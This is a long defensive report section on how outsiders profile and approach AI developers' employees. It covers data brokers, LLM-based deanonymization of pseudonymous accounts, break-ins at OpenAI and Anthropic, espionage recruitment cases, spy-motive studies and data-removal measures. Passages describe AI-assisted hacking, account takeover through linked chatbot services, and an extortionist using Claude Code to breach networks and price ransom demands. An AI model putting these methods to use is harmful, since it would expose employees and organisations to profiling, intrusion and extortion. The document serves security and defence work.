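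Sherman and colleagues describe two older cases that show what such matching reveals. New York Times reporters used one dataset to follow military officials home at night, and a nonprofit identified a Catholic priest in data that seems to have come from apps such as the dating app Grindr, then exposed him as gay. An AI engineer's phone would leave a similar trail between home, the office and anywhere they would rather keep private. Limiting app permissions reduces the data collected, so an audit should cover the employee's phone settings as well as the brokers' files.

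### How harmless details identify one person

Linkage works because each detail rules out most of the remaining candidates. Suppose an adversary is confident that an anonymous forum account belongs to one of a developer's 5,000 employees. The owner has mentioned four unremarkable things over several years.

| Detail | Share of staff it fits | Other employees who still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Studied physics | 1 in 10 | 500 |
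| Once lived in Toronto | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| Has twins | 1 in 50 | 0.4 |
| Plays the cello | 1 in 50 | 0.008 |

The last column starts with the 4,999 employees who did not write the posts and multiplies by each share in turn. After three details, the expected number of other matches is 0.4, so there is roughly a 67% chance that nobody else fits. After the fourth, the chance is above 99%, even though the writer never mentioned a name, a job title or an employer's secret.

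The calculation assumes that the details are independent, but in practice they often aren't. If the developer had recruited heavily from one physics department in Toronto, the second detail would rule out far fewer people. The calculation also assumes that the adversary knows all four details about each of the 5,000 employees, which purchased records could help fill in. With enough accurate attributes, identification is close to certain. Sherman and colleagues cite research that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to re-identify 99.98% of Americans in a dataset.

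The risk to an employee comes from their posts taken together rather than from any single post, so advice to avoid posting "sensitive" information does not address it. A separate account protects its owner better if it is short-lived or covers only one subject.

### What language models do to the cost

Until recently, matching pseudonymous accounts to real people was so tedious that most accounts were protected. Someone had to read thousands of posts and notice that a stray remark fitted a particular career. Language models can do this reading, and *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment to measure how well they do it.

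The experimenters collected 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners also had accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They knew the correct pairs because the owners had put their LinkedIn addresses in their Hacker News biographies. The experimenters had a language model strip names, links and other direct identifiers from the biographies, and mixed the 995 matching accounts into a pool of about 89,000 active users. The task was to find the account in the pool that belonged to the owner of a given LinkedIn profile.

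This task is close to that of an adversary who has a list of a developer's employees and wants to know what they write anonymously. Hacker News is also a likely place to find AI staff. But two features of the design make the task easier than the adversary's, so a developer should not apply the success rate directly to its own employees.

The people in the experiment had published the link themselves, so they probably wrote more freely about their work and home towns than someone who keeps an account separate on purpose. Removing the link from their biographies does not make their comments more guarded.

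Every LinkedIn profile also had a true match in the pool, whereas a real adversary does not know whether a given employee has an account. Precision depends heavily on how many employees have one. Suppose a system finds the right account for half of the people who have one and names a wrong account for 5% of everyone it looks up. If all of 1,000 employees have accounts, it returns 500 correct matches and 50 wrong ones, for a precision of 91%. If only 100 of them have accounts, it returns 50 correct matches and 50 wrong ones, and precision falls to 50%, although recall is 50% in both cases.

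Even an unreliable method matters if it is cheap enough. A person who spent one minute on each of the pool's 89,000 accounts would need almost 1,500 hours, or about 37 working weeks. Having a model read a thousand tokens from every account would cost less than $445 in computing, at RAND's 2024 figure of under half a cent per thousand tokens. That is within the $1,000 budget of RAND's weakest class of attacker, OC1, though such an attacker would still have to check the matches and find a use for them.

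Auditors should assume that a stranger can connect an employee's old pseudonymous accounts to their name, unless the accounts contain very little information. The employee can usually judge this better than an auditor, by rereading the accounts and counting the details a colleague would recognise. Having the employee do this also avoids creating a new record of the link.

### Shares, salaries and chatbot accounts

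Unlike soldiers, many employees of the leading AI developers hold shares or options worth more than several years' salary, and OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public. A data broker's estimate of net worth probably misses these holdings while the company is private, but an outsider can make a rough guess from an employee's start date and job title.

A rich employee has less need of a bribe and more to lose from taking one, but is also a better target for criminals who want the money itself. An employee whose wealth is in shares they cannot yet sell may still be short of cash, perhaps with a tax bill to pay. An audit that records only "high net worth" would miss this financial pressure.

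Salaries are partly public. The US Department of Labor publishes data from employers' applications to hire foreign specialists, including the employer, job title, place of work and wage. The files do not name the worker, but a colleague may be able to guess who it is from the title if the job is unusual and the office is small. The data exposes immigrants' pay more than other workers', although many job adverts now state a pay range whoever is hired.

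Chatbot accounts may hold the most revealing material. People ask chatbots about symptoms, quarrels, debts and whether to resign, and the account keeps these conversations in their own words. Little of what a data broker infers from shopping records is as revealing, and unlike the clearance files stolen from the US government, the conversations are up to date. An account can also give access to data held in other services. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, ChatGPT's connections to outside services, generally released in December 2025, let users link it to their calendars, email and cloud storage.

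### The Hacktron break-in at OpenAI

On 25 July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got into ChatGPT accounts belonging to OpenAI employees. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) describes one account, but Hacktron claimed "multiple" in its own post, quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). The researchers combined a weakness in the third-party software that runs OpenAI's discussion forum with a flaw in how employees signed in.

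The accounts mattered because they could be linked to other services. Mediafax's *Război între AI-uri* explains that users can give ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool Codex access to email, the messaging service Slack and the code-hosting service GitHub, so a single hijacked account could in theory expose all of them. Hacktron reached OpenAI's private code through such a link and submitted a harmless change as proof. It says this took under 72 hours from first discovery to reaching the code.

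Hacktron was working within OpenAI's bug bounty programme and said it stopped at that point without studying or downloading the code. OpenAI thanked the researchers and told the news agency AFP that it had fixed the flaws. OpenAI fixed them within 14 hours of the report and paid $6,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*.

Hacktron showed that an outsider could have read employees' conversations, though there is no sign that its researchers looked for private ones. They had an advantage over an ordinary criminal because they used a version of Claude with fewer restrictions on hacking, which Anthropic reserves for authorised security researchers. A state could use its own models for hacking without Anthropic's permission.

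An audit should check what each employee has connected to their chatbot account and whether they use a work account for personal questions. An employee can disconnect a mailbox or delete old conversations in a few minutes, so these are among the easiest improvements to make.

### The Cathedral intrusion at Anthropic

In early October 2026, Cathedral Systems, a young security company founded by former employees of the US Department of Government Efficiency, told Anthropic that it had got into some of Anthropic's internal systems. Its researchers had spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. They then used AI agents to attack the business software that Anthropic gets from other firms, and the agents found a way in within 12 hours.

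The agents reached meeting transcripts, information on salaries and job offers, and Slack messages, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Salaries and offers are unusually useful for compiling profiles because the employer has already matched them to the right people. A job offer may also reveal the size of a shareholding, which a data broker would have to guess.

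Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, human-resources and IT systems. In statements quoted by the press, it mentioned contact details for customers and partners and basic account records, but not salaries. The company said that Cathedral had not reached source code or model weights, that its own monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also informed federal officials, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*.

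The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Инк reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of breaking the rules of its testing programme by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both had a financial interest in how serious the findings appeared, since Cathedral sells security services and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, works for neither and is perhaps the best guide. He reviewed the findings, called them serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

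A search of public pages and brokers' files would not have found this exposure. A full audit therefore has to include the employer's own records about its staff and list the suppliers that hold them. It should also cover what colleagues can look up, including calendars and travel plans, which deserve the same protection as pay. According to The Indian Express, prosecutors say that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device, used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

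### Scoring the results

A list of everything strangers can learn about a hundred employees is too long to act on. A simple score can rank the employees, if it reflects that an adversary needs several things at once. One way is to grade each employee from 1 to 3 on the value of their access, how visible that access is, and how much a stranger could learn about their private life, then multiply the grades.

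| Invented employee | Value of access | Visibility | Private data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known research lead | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Storage administrator | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Press officer | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The administrator has the highest score, although few outsiders have heard of them. Their visibility grade is already the lowest possible, so the developer can reduce the score by either narrowing their access or helping them remove private data. Lowering the private data grade to 1 would cut the score to 3.

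The grade for private data should depend on its price, sensitivity and accuracy, and on how reliably it can be matched to the right person. A correct home address that anyone can see for free should get a higher grade than a vague wealth category that costs 20 cents. Recording urgent findings separately, such as threats against someone whose address is public, also helps because an average grade can hide them.

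These scores only rank people, so a score of 9 does not mean one and a half times the danger of a score of 6. Nobody has tested whether adversaries approach the employees who score highest. A developer can check whether it is improving by comparing the same people's scores a year apart, though some scores are likely to rise after a new breach through no fault of the employees.

### How errors limit the adversary too

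The list of active-duty personnel around Washington that Duke bought from Broker 6 was 51% female and 72% Republican, compared with about 17% and 34% for the whole force in government and survey figures. Sherman and colleagues suggest that the broker may have drawn on an unusual segment of the military. Some entries may also be wrong, for instance if the broker listed service members' wives as service members.

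Other faults are easier to spot. In Broker 6's second dataset, the religion field was empty for 52% of people, and some records gave a total of two children but listed the ages and sexes of three. Broker 3's health data listed one person as having all 15 conditions, from asthma to Alzheimer's disease. Broker 3 promised at least 90% accuracy, but the only verification process it described was for email addresses.

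Errors accumulate across a profile, so a 10% error rate does more damage than it seems to. If each of the four details in the cellist example independently has a 90% chance of being right, all four will be right only about 66% of the time (0.9^4). An adversary who requires an exact match would therefore discard the right person about a third of the time, while one who accepts near misses would keep more people unconnected to the account.

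Guesses about motive are even less reliable, because the circumstances an adversary looks for are uncommon. Suppose 250 of 5,000 employees have serious debts. A broker's debt indicator that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else would flag 200 people with serious debts and 475 without. More than two thirds of the approaches based on it would go to people without serious debts, any of whom might report the contact.

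Errors in other people's records do not protect an employee whose own record is correct. A developer should not add false entries or leave errors in place as camouflage, because a wrong record can harm the person it describes when they apply for a loan or a flat. It can also lead a stranger to offer to settle debts the person does not have. The person will find such an offer easier to understand if the audit has already shown them the false entry.

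## Recognising how personal information is used to approach an employee

Personal information helps an adversary choose a believable reason to contact an employee. An adversary who knows only the employee's field can offer a consulting fee, but one who also knows about their children, home country or private troubles can tailor an offer or threat to them. Employees can rarely verify a stranger's identity, but they can notice what the stranger asks for, how the requests change, and who they are asked not to tell.

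At least one intelligence service has gathered personal data to choose recruits. *Safeguarding Academia*, an August 2025 bulletin from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, describes the case of Ji Chaoqun, whom China's Ministry of State Security recruited before he came to study in the United States. The ministry told him to collect information on American aerospace engineers it might recruit. According to the 2018 criminal complaint against him, Ji bought reports on eight people from American background-check websites and sent them to his handlers disguised as exam questions. The bulletin does not report that the ministry recruited any of the engineers.

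### Consulting fees and recruiters

Paid advice is probably the easiest pretext, because specialists often sell it legally. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center describes a South Korean consulting firm that advertised for American semiconductor experts, offered more than $300 an hour and did not name its clients. The firm was a front for China's army. Its rate equals about $600,000 for a 2,000-hour year, which a senior AI researcher would not find suspiciously high.

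Expert networks, companies that arrange paid conversations between specialists and clients, are harder to judge because many do legitimate business. In the 2023 fiscal year, some contacted employees of US defence contractors and offered to pay for consultations on subjects such as missiles and fighter aircraft. Occasionally they sent questions that nobody could answer without revealing sensitive or export-controlled information. The networks operated from Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States as well as from China and Russia, so an employee can infer little about the client from a network's address.

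The first request may be harmless. Roman Rozhavsky, who runs counterintelligence at the FBI, said in a 2026 video that the law firm Steptoe summarises that foreign intelligence officers use AI-generated personas and online consulting companies to contact Americans. They may ask for a research paper or policy analysis, then move on to classified or proprietary information. Language models write fluent messages, so clumsy English is no longer a useful warning sign.

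This kind of approach needs little personal data beyond a job title, a list of publications and contact details. Knowing that the person has just lost a job would help the adversary decide when to make contact. The employee may notice that the client stays anonymous, that each task comes closer to their employer's secrets than the last, or that the contact wants to move from official channels to a private one. None of these signs proves bad intent. Ordinary recruiters, for example, also ask for a private phone number.

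Many of these approaches begin on LinkedIn. In November 2025 Britain's domestic security service, MI5, warned members of Parliament and their staff about two LinkedIn profiles in the names of headhunters. MI5 said the profiles' owners were working for China's Ministry of State Security. The Chinese embassy in London called the accusation a fabrication. Two years earlier, MI5's director general had said Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online, but MI5 did not say how many of those approaches succeeded. The 2025 alert concerned people in politics, but a false headhunter could use nearly the same approach on an engineer.

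### Job offers

A job offer can be worth far more than a consulting fee, and it gives the recruiter an acceptable reason to ask about someone's past work. A National Counterintelligence and Security Center bulletin reports that a recruitment centre backed by the Chinese government offered a materials expert at a US government laboratory $550,000 a year in research funding, subsidised housing and free education for family members. A consulting firm elsewhere in the region offered researchers school places for their children. It is unclear from the bulletin whether either recruiter had looked into anyone's family first. But a recruiter who knew the ages of someone's children could judge whether to mention schools. Sherman and colleagues bought this information from a broker as part of a 25-cent record.

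Taking a paid job at a foreign institution is not in itself a crime. Charles Lieber, a former head of Harvard's chemistry department, had a contract with Wuhan University of Technology for up to $50,000 a month, with up to $150,000 for living expenses and about $1.5 million for joint research. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of lying to federal authorities about the arrangement and of failing to report income. He spent two days in prison and six months confined to his home.

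Mint reports that in January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI material. A Chinese company had offered him a job as chief technology officer.

A candidate can often tell from the interview that something is wrong. A genuine employer mostly wants to know what the candidate can do, whereas someone after secrets will keep asking how the candidate's current employer does its work. An offer that depends on bringing documents, or on hiding the new job from the current employer, is a much clearer warning sign than a high salary.

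### How Saudi Arabia recruited two Twitter employees

The fullest public account of a government cultivating staff at a technology company concerns Twitter. *Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Letitia Wu (2019), describes how Saudi officials came to know Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's partnerships with media figures in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who helped keep the site running. These are allegations, and only those against Abouammo have gone to trial.

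Abouammo's job at Twitter was to help people like the ones who recruited him. In April 2014 a public relations firm working for the Saudi embassy asked Twitter to verify a presenter's account, and Twitter gave Abouammo the task. In June he arranged an office tour for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs. One visitor was an official who worked for a member of the royal family. Abouammo emailed the official his personal phone number the same day, and the official later sent him photographs of the visit.

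They met again in London that December, and the official gave Abouammo a Hublot watch. A week later Abouammo looked at the private details of a prominent critic of the Saudi royal family, who had more than a million followers. In January the official began writing to Abouammo's personal email address as well as his work one, and attached a document about the critic. In February the official sent $100,000 to an account in Lebanon that a relative of Abouammo's had just opened.

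The official didn't need stolen or purchased records for any of this, because Abouammo's role was public and he supplied the phone number himself. Until London, he could reasonably have thought he was doing his job well. The watch was the first clear warning. Twitter required staff to report gifts worth more than $100, and Abouammo valued this one at $42,000 when he later tried to sell it.

Prosecutors proved two payments of $100,000 in addition to the watch, and the judge ordered Abouammo to forfeit the total of $242,000, according to the Justice Department's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*. Wu also lists a third payment of $100,000, which the official sent to Abouammo's consulting company after he left Twitter.

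Abouammo's appeal has changed little so far. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2024 but told the trial judge to reconsider the sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee's Saudi Spying Case* (2025). On 11 June 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned one conviction, for falsifying an invoice to mislead the FBI. Prosecutors had tried that charge in California, although Abouammo made the invoice at his home in Seattle. The ruling did not affect his other convictions, including the one for acting as an unregistered foreign agent, according to the Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. *Ahmad Abouammo v. United States* (2026) sent the case back to the appeals court, a year after Abouammo had left prison.

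### An appeal to loyalty

Alzabarah's recruitment began with his nationality. Ahmed Almutairi, who ran a Saudi marketing company and acted as go-between, phoned him in February 2015. Within days, Alzabarah had sent Almutairi his CV and the two had had dinner together. Almutairi then posted a photograph of them online and remarked that his friend was the only Saudi at Twitter, which made Alzabarah the only candidate for anyone who wanted a Saudi citizen inside the company.

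In May, Almutairi called Alzabarah from Washington, where he had met members of a royal delegation. Alzabarah wrote to his wife that Almutairi "told them about me and everything about me", and that the director of a royal's private office now wanted to see him. Alzabarah flew across the country the next day and stayed less than 12 hours. Wu alleges that he began opening Twitter users' private data within a week and had looked at more than 6,000 accounts by November.

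A citizen will find it hard to treat a request from the royal court as an ordinary business contact, and Alzabarah had studied in America on a Saudi scholarship. Saudi authorities probably had records on him from the scholarship before he joined Twitter. A government mainly needs to find out where its citizens abroad work now, since it can use its own records instead of stealing or buying data on them.

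Alzabarah soon had other motives besides loyalty. In June, he drafted a note asking the official whether they might qualify for a reward that a Saudi ministry had announced. In July, he wrote that he had expected help with a problem of his father's, "at least for what we did for them", according to Middle East Eye's *How Saudi Arabia infiltrated Twitter with bribes and bling*. If he sent such requests, his contacts could learn what he needed without searching for it. Alzabarah went to Saudi Arabia rather than face trial, so no court has tested the allegations.

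The warning sign in an approach like this is the request that follows the first contact. An employee in his position might have noticed that a dinner led quickly to a summons with a day's notice, and that a stranger had described him in detail to a foreign government. Both can have an innocent explanation, because two years after studying or working in a country, most people still have friends there who know its officials.

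### Bribes at Tesla and Coinbase

In July 2020 a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov sent a WhatsApp message to a Tesla employee in Nevada, a Russian immigrant whom he had met years before. He flew to the United States, drove to Nevada and spent several days sightseeing with the employee, as Fortune (2020) recounts. Kriuchkov then asked the employee to plant malicious software in Tesla's network so that his associates could copy the company's data and threaten to publish it. They hoped to extort $4 million.

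Kriuchkov promised $1 million for this, according to the Justice Department's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* (2020), although SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot* puts the offer at $500,000. He also handed over a disposable phone, with instructions to keep it in airplane mode until the money arrived.

The employee told Tesla, and Tesla called the FBI, which arrested Kriuchkov in Los Angeles in August. The Justice Department's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* describes his guilty plea without naming Tesla. A judge sentenced him to time served, and he faced deportation. His group had spent several weeks on the plot and apparently earned nothing from it.

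Kriuchkov, too, seems to have relied on an old acquaintance and a shared language rather than on a compiled profile. He might have learned from financial records how much to offer, but not that the employee would report him. The sum he offered is a poor guide to what an AI employee would be offered, because the group targeting Tesla wanted a ransom of $4 million, whereas a copy of a leading model could save a thief the far larger cost of training one.

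The criminals who targeted the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had more success with people who could be bribed for less money. In May 2025, Coinbase disclosed that the criminals had paid customer-support workers abroad, including contractors, to copy customers' records. The theft affected 69,461 people. The stolen records included home addresses, images of identity documents and account balances. The criminals wanted this information so they could pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money.

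They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase refused, dismissed the workers and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests. It estimated the cost of the incident at $180–400 million, but did not state the size of the bribes in its announcement. In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive said that police in Hyderabad, India, had arrested a former support agent.

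A criminal who wants to bribe a support worker needs to know who works for the contractor and how to reach them. Social media profiles often reveal both. The criminal has less need to know the details of anyone's debts when the offer is large compared with what all the workers earn. The worker will usually recognise the bribe, but may not realise how much harm a few photographs of a screen can do, or that whoever pays for them will then have proof of a crime and can demand more.

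The data stolen from Coinbase could also help adversaries approach other people. It linked customers' names and addresses to their balances, and some of those customers probably worked for AI developers.

### Friendship and romance

Befriending someone takes longer than offering a bribe, but it gives the adversary time to learn things no database contains, such as how the person feels about their manager. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, a Russian intelligence operative posing as a Brazilian graduate student studied at Johns Hopkins University in Washington from 2018 to 2020. Many of the operative's classmates went on to government jobs. Such friendships can begin before the target has access to anything sensitive, so a search of an employee's recent contacts may miss them.

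An adversary can use romance to recruit an insider without paying them. Mariam Thompson, a contract linguist for the US military in Iraq, gave the names of American intelligence sources to a Lebanese man she was romantically interested in. She believed he would pass them to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. In June 2021 a US court sentenced her to 23 years in prison.

An adversary can use an employee's hobbies, favourite places, dating profiles or recent divorce to arrange a meeting that seems natural. The bulletin lists both unusual interest in a person's work and unusual knowledge of it as warning signs. A new friend who already knows something about the employee's work is more suspicious than one who asks about it, because such knowledge is rarer and harder to explain innocently. In San Francisco almost anyone might ask an AI researcher about their job, including a parent at the playground,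 like the spy in one of OpenAI's training scenarios.

More specific questions are also a stronger warning sign. A professor in Michigan accepted a Chinese student who said she came from a civilian institution but in fact came from a college for military officers. He said she had pressed him for sensitive details and seemed to want them for military satellites. Someone who is merely curious about AI has little reason to ask again about a technical detail that a researcher has declined to discuss.

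### Pressure through relatives abroad

Governments threaten people through their families. Amnesty International's *Nowhere Feels Safe* (2020) collected accounts from Uyghurs, members of a mostly Muslim minority in China, who lived abroad. Some said Chinese police had tried to make them inform on other exiles by putting pressure on their relatives at home. This is recruitment, though the police wanted information about people rather than technology.

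The threat can also come from someone who is not an official. In April 2024 a US court sentenced a Chinese student in Boston to nine months in prison for stalking and threatening a fellow student who had posted fliers supporting democracy in China. The offender had threatened to tell China's security services about her so that they could target her family. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center classes this as repression and does not claim that anyone tried to recruit the victim.

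These two cases show that some employees with family in China have good reason to be afraid, though neither involves an AI developer or shows how often such pressure succeeds. According to the bulletin, the concern is China's government and intelligence services, and Chinese people and Chinese Americans are often their victims.

According to Mint, several members of the Trump administration have called technology companies' employment of Chinese nationals a security weakness and alleged that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. Evidence that a government threatens families does not show that the people it threatens give in, and these employees may have no relatives whom it can easily reach. Employees of other origins may face the same pressure if their families live under a repressive government.

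Removing records from American data brokers does little to stop a government from approaching an employee through her family, because the government already knows who its citizens' parents are. It may not know that she now works on a particular model, and she and her employer have some control over whether that is public. The first sign of an approach may come from her family, for example when a cousin asks unusually specific questions about her job, or her parents mention that an official has visited and would like to talk to her.

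### Blackmail

In 2020 someone who had stolen records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, wrote to patients and demanded €200 in bitcoin from each to keep their therapy notes private. A spy with the same notes could have demanded workplace access instead of money.

A criminal can now automate some of the preparation. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that an extortionist had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The extortionist used it to break into networks, sort the stolen files, analyse victims' financial records to decide how much to demand, and write the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic closed the accounts.

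This is the best evidence that software can turn stolen financial records into an extortion demand. A person's bank statements are shorter and simpler than a hospital's accounts, so the same analysis should work on an individual. But the evidence comes from Anthropic's own investigation, the victims were organisations, and the extortionist wanted cash. An extortionist can partly calculate how much a hospital can pay from its accounts, but it is much harder to infer from records whether an engineer would betray an employer to stop a secret being exposed.

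Employees will almost always recognise blackmail, but they may not recognise the steps that led to it. A blackmailer who has no secret to exploit can create one, for example by paying an employee for a harmless report and later threatening to tell the employer about the payment. Blackmailers usually tell the victim not to talk to anyone about the threat. They may also bluff, for example by using an old password found in a breach to pretend they have found much more.

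### Does debt make spies?

Intelligence officers often group the reasons for spying as MICE: money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the scheme to a memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. The money motive is commonly taken to mean that people in debt are likely to sell secrets. *Technological, Social, and Economic Trends That Are Increasing U.S. Vulnerability* warned that more American insiders had financial problems and gambling addictions, which "can provide impetus for workplace theft".

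PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, has tested such beliefs against a database of offenders. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, Herbig (2017) studied 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offences since 1947. Money was a motive for 41% of those who began before 1980 and 45% of those who began in the 1980s, but only 28% of the 67 who began in 1990 or later.

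Among those 67, divided loyalties came second at 22%. Grievance and ingratiation (the wish to please someone) were almost tied for third, and coercion ranked lower. Blackmail therefore accounts for few of the cases that became public, although it is the approach for which stolen personal records would be most useful.

An earlier study by Herbig covered the same period up to 2008. Summaries by the Federation of American Scientists (2008) and The Washington Times (2008) give figures that can be compared with the later ones.

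| Americans who began spying in 1990 or later | Herbig's 2008 study | Herbig's 2017 study |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 37 | 67 |
| Money | 27% (sole or main motive) | 28% (a motive) |
| Loyalty | 46% (ideology or foreign allegiance as sole or main motive) | 22% (divided loyalties) |
| Received no payment | 80% | 68% |
| Volunteered | two thirds | 60% |

The share of people motivated by money is almost the same in both studies. The share motivated by loyalty seems to have halved, but the studies define loyalty differently, and the later one has many more cases. The first study covers only 37 people, so each accounts for almost three percentage points. The safest conclusion is that money matters in a minority of recent cases and that the exact shares are uncertain.

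The 2017 study also allows a rough estimate of how many offenders an adversary could have found through a compiled profile. Of the 67 offenders, 40% were recruits rather than volunteers, and a foreign intelligence service had recruited 60% of those, which comes to 24% of the total, or about 16 people. The others volunteered or were recruited through family or friends, so a recruiter was unlikely to have found them through a profile.

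Someone can also be motivated by money without being in debt. Abouammo put some of his Saudi payments towards the deposit on a home in Seattle. Wu does not describe him as being in financial trouble, so he may simply have wanted a better house.

As with nationality, even a real link between debt and spying would be weak evidence about any one employee. Suppose one employee in 10,000 is a spy, 10% of all employees have serious debts, and 28% of spies do, which assumes that a money motive always comes from debt. The chance that an indebted employee is a spy is 0.28 × 0.0001 / 0.10, or about 1 in 3,600. That is almost three times the average, but still far too low to justify suspicion. Suspecting everyone in debt would also give employees a reason to hide their debts, which would make them easier to exploit.

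PERSEREC's later work suggests looking at behaviour rather than personal circumstances. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) examined 83 cases from 1985 to 2017 in which people took information or other resources from the Defense Department. It found no demographic profile of an offender, according to PERSEREC, but it did find common kinds of behaviour before the arrest. Each gave the department a chance to step in and perhaps bring the person back to productive work.

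### What records of caught offenders leave out

Studies of offenders include only people who agreed to spy and were caught. They leave out the Tesla employee, who refused, and people who ignored a recruiter's message or paid off a blackmailer in secret. Without knowing how many people in the same position refused, nobody can calculate how likely debt, loneliness or a grievance is to make an approach succeed.

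Skilled spies may also be missing from the data. If an intelligence service trains its recruits to avoid detection, and volunteers make more mistakes, then volunteers will be overrepresented among the people who get caught. The estimate of 16 recruits in 67 would then be too low, though nobody knows by how much.

The low rates of payment also need careful interpretation. The 2017 study counts leakers such as Edward Snowden, who gave secrets to journalists, along with people who sold secrets to governments. Investigators also stopped a quarter of the recent offenders before they passed anything on. Both the leakers and the offenders who were stopped raise the share who received no money, but those who were stopped may have hoped for some.

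Government vetting makes it harder to measure how debt affects the risk of spying. Officials check applicants' finances before granting a clearance, so people with serious debts are less likely to get access to secrets they could sell. A weak link between debt and spying among cleared staff might mean that debt matters little, or that the checks screen out the people most at risk. An AI developer that does not screen for debt could find a stronger link than the Defense Department did.

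An AI researcher's shares may make a bribe like the one Abouammo took less tempting, but wealth does not remove the other motives in Herbig's data, and it may strengthen some of them. A rich researcher can still feel that a colleague got the credit for their work. A researcher who believes that a company is building something dangerous, or that everyone should have access to what it is building, may not want payment at all.

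The best-paid employees may also have less reason to sell what they know to a spy, because a rival can hire them openly. Support workers, cleaners and contractors rarely have shares or competing offers, and the Coinbase theft is a better guide to their situation than the studies of American spies. An adversary may find that a small bribe would make the most difference to the person with the least interesting profile.

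## Reducing the personal data that outsiders can buy

A developer can make its staff harder to profile by publishing less about them and by helping them remove their records from data brokers' files. It should offer this help to the whole workforce, including support workers and contractors. If it enrolls only the people who can access its model weights in a data-removal service, that service will hold a list of those people.

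The measures below come in rough order of effect. That order is a judgement, because tests of removal count deleted records, not prevented approaches.

### Publishing less about who has access

An employer can edit its staff page at almost no cost and without anyone's permission. It should also review job adverts, speakers' biographies and notes on who contributed what to a paper. It should change whole categories at once, for instance by giving everyone in infrastructure the same public title, so that the people with access don't stand out.

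If an auditor's list of 50 likely names included 20 people with access before the change and five after it, an adversary using the same material would have to approach about ten people for each one with access, instead of two or three. The change helps most with new hires and staff moving into sensitive roles, because the old titles of people who have held such roles for years survive in archived pages and colleagues' posts.

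### Removing brokers' listings

Some data brokers run people-search sites, where anyone can look up a name and find an address, a phone number and relatives. Others sell lists to businesses, as the brokers in the Duke University study did. Paid removal services mostly deal with the people-search sites.

In 2024 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, signed volunteers up for seven data-removal services and checked 13 people-search sites for their listings. After four months the services had removed 35% of the listings. Opting out by hand removed 70%, and the two best services removed 68% and 65%. One of those two cost about $20 a year, so a higher price doesn't reliably mean a better service.

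*Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested four services and found that they removed 48% of the records they had identified. But participants recognised only 41% of the identified records as their own. An employer therefore shouldn't judge a service by the number of removals it reports, because many of the removed records may belong to other people.

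Even if 70% of removals succeed, most people can still be found. An employee whose address appears on ten sites would still be listed on three of them, on average. If the removals are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.7^10, or about 3%. Removal works better against an adversary who checks only one or two sites, or who buys a list from a single broker.

Deleted listings can come back, since brokers keep buying new data and may not recognise the person who asked them to delete the old record. An employer should pay for repeated removal, not just one round, and have someone search for a sample of employees every few months to see whether their listings have returned. Partners and adult children at the same address need to make their own requests, because a stranger could otherwise find the employee's home by looking up one of them.

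### California's single deletion request

California's Delete Act lets a resident send one deletion request to every data broker registered with the state. The Delete Request and Opt-out Platform opened on 1 January 2026, according to Venable's *Data Brokers and Their Partners Navigate New Compliance Regimes* (2026). Since 1 August, registered brokers have had to collect new requests from the platform at least every 45 days and delete the matching records. They must also keep deleting any new data they acquire about the same person, so listings are less likely to return than after a single opt-out.

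The request is free and covers brokers that sell lists as well as people-search sites, so it is probably the most useful thing an employee in San Francisco can do about this in fifteen minutes. Only California residents can use it, so staff in Seattle, New York or London generally can't.

The Act has large exemptions. It doesn't cover information that a company collected directly from its own customers, data that federal credit-reporting, financial-privacy or health-privacy laws already govern, or public government records such as property deeds. The request therefore won't remove an employee's credit file or the deed to their house.

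California's regulator has so far focused mostly on whether brokers register. It fined a Virginia broker $36,400 for registering late and got the company to promise to honour requests from the platform, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker* reports that an Iowa broker settled claims that it had failed to register and demanded unnecessary information from people opting out.

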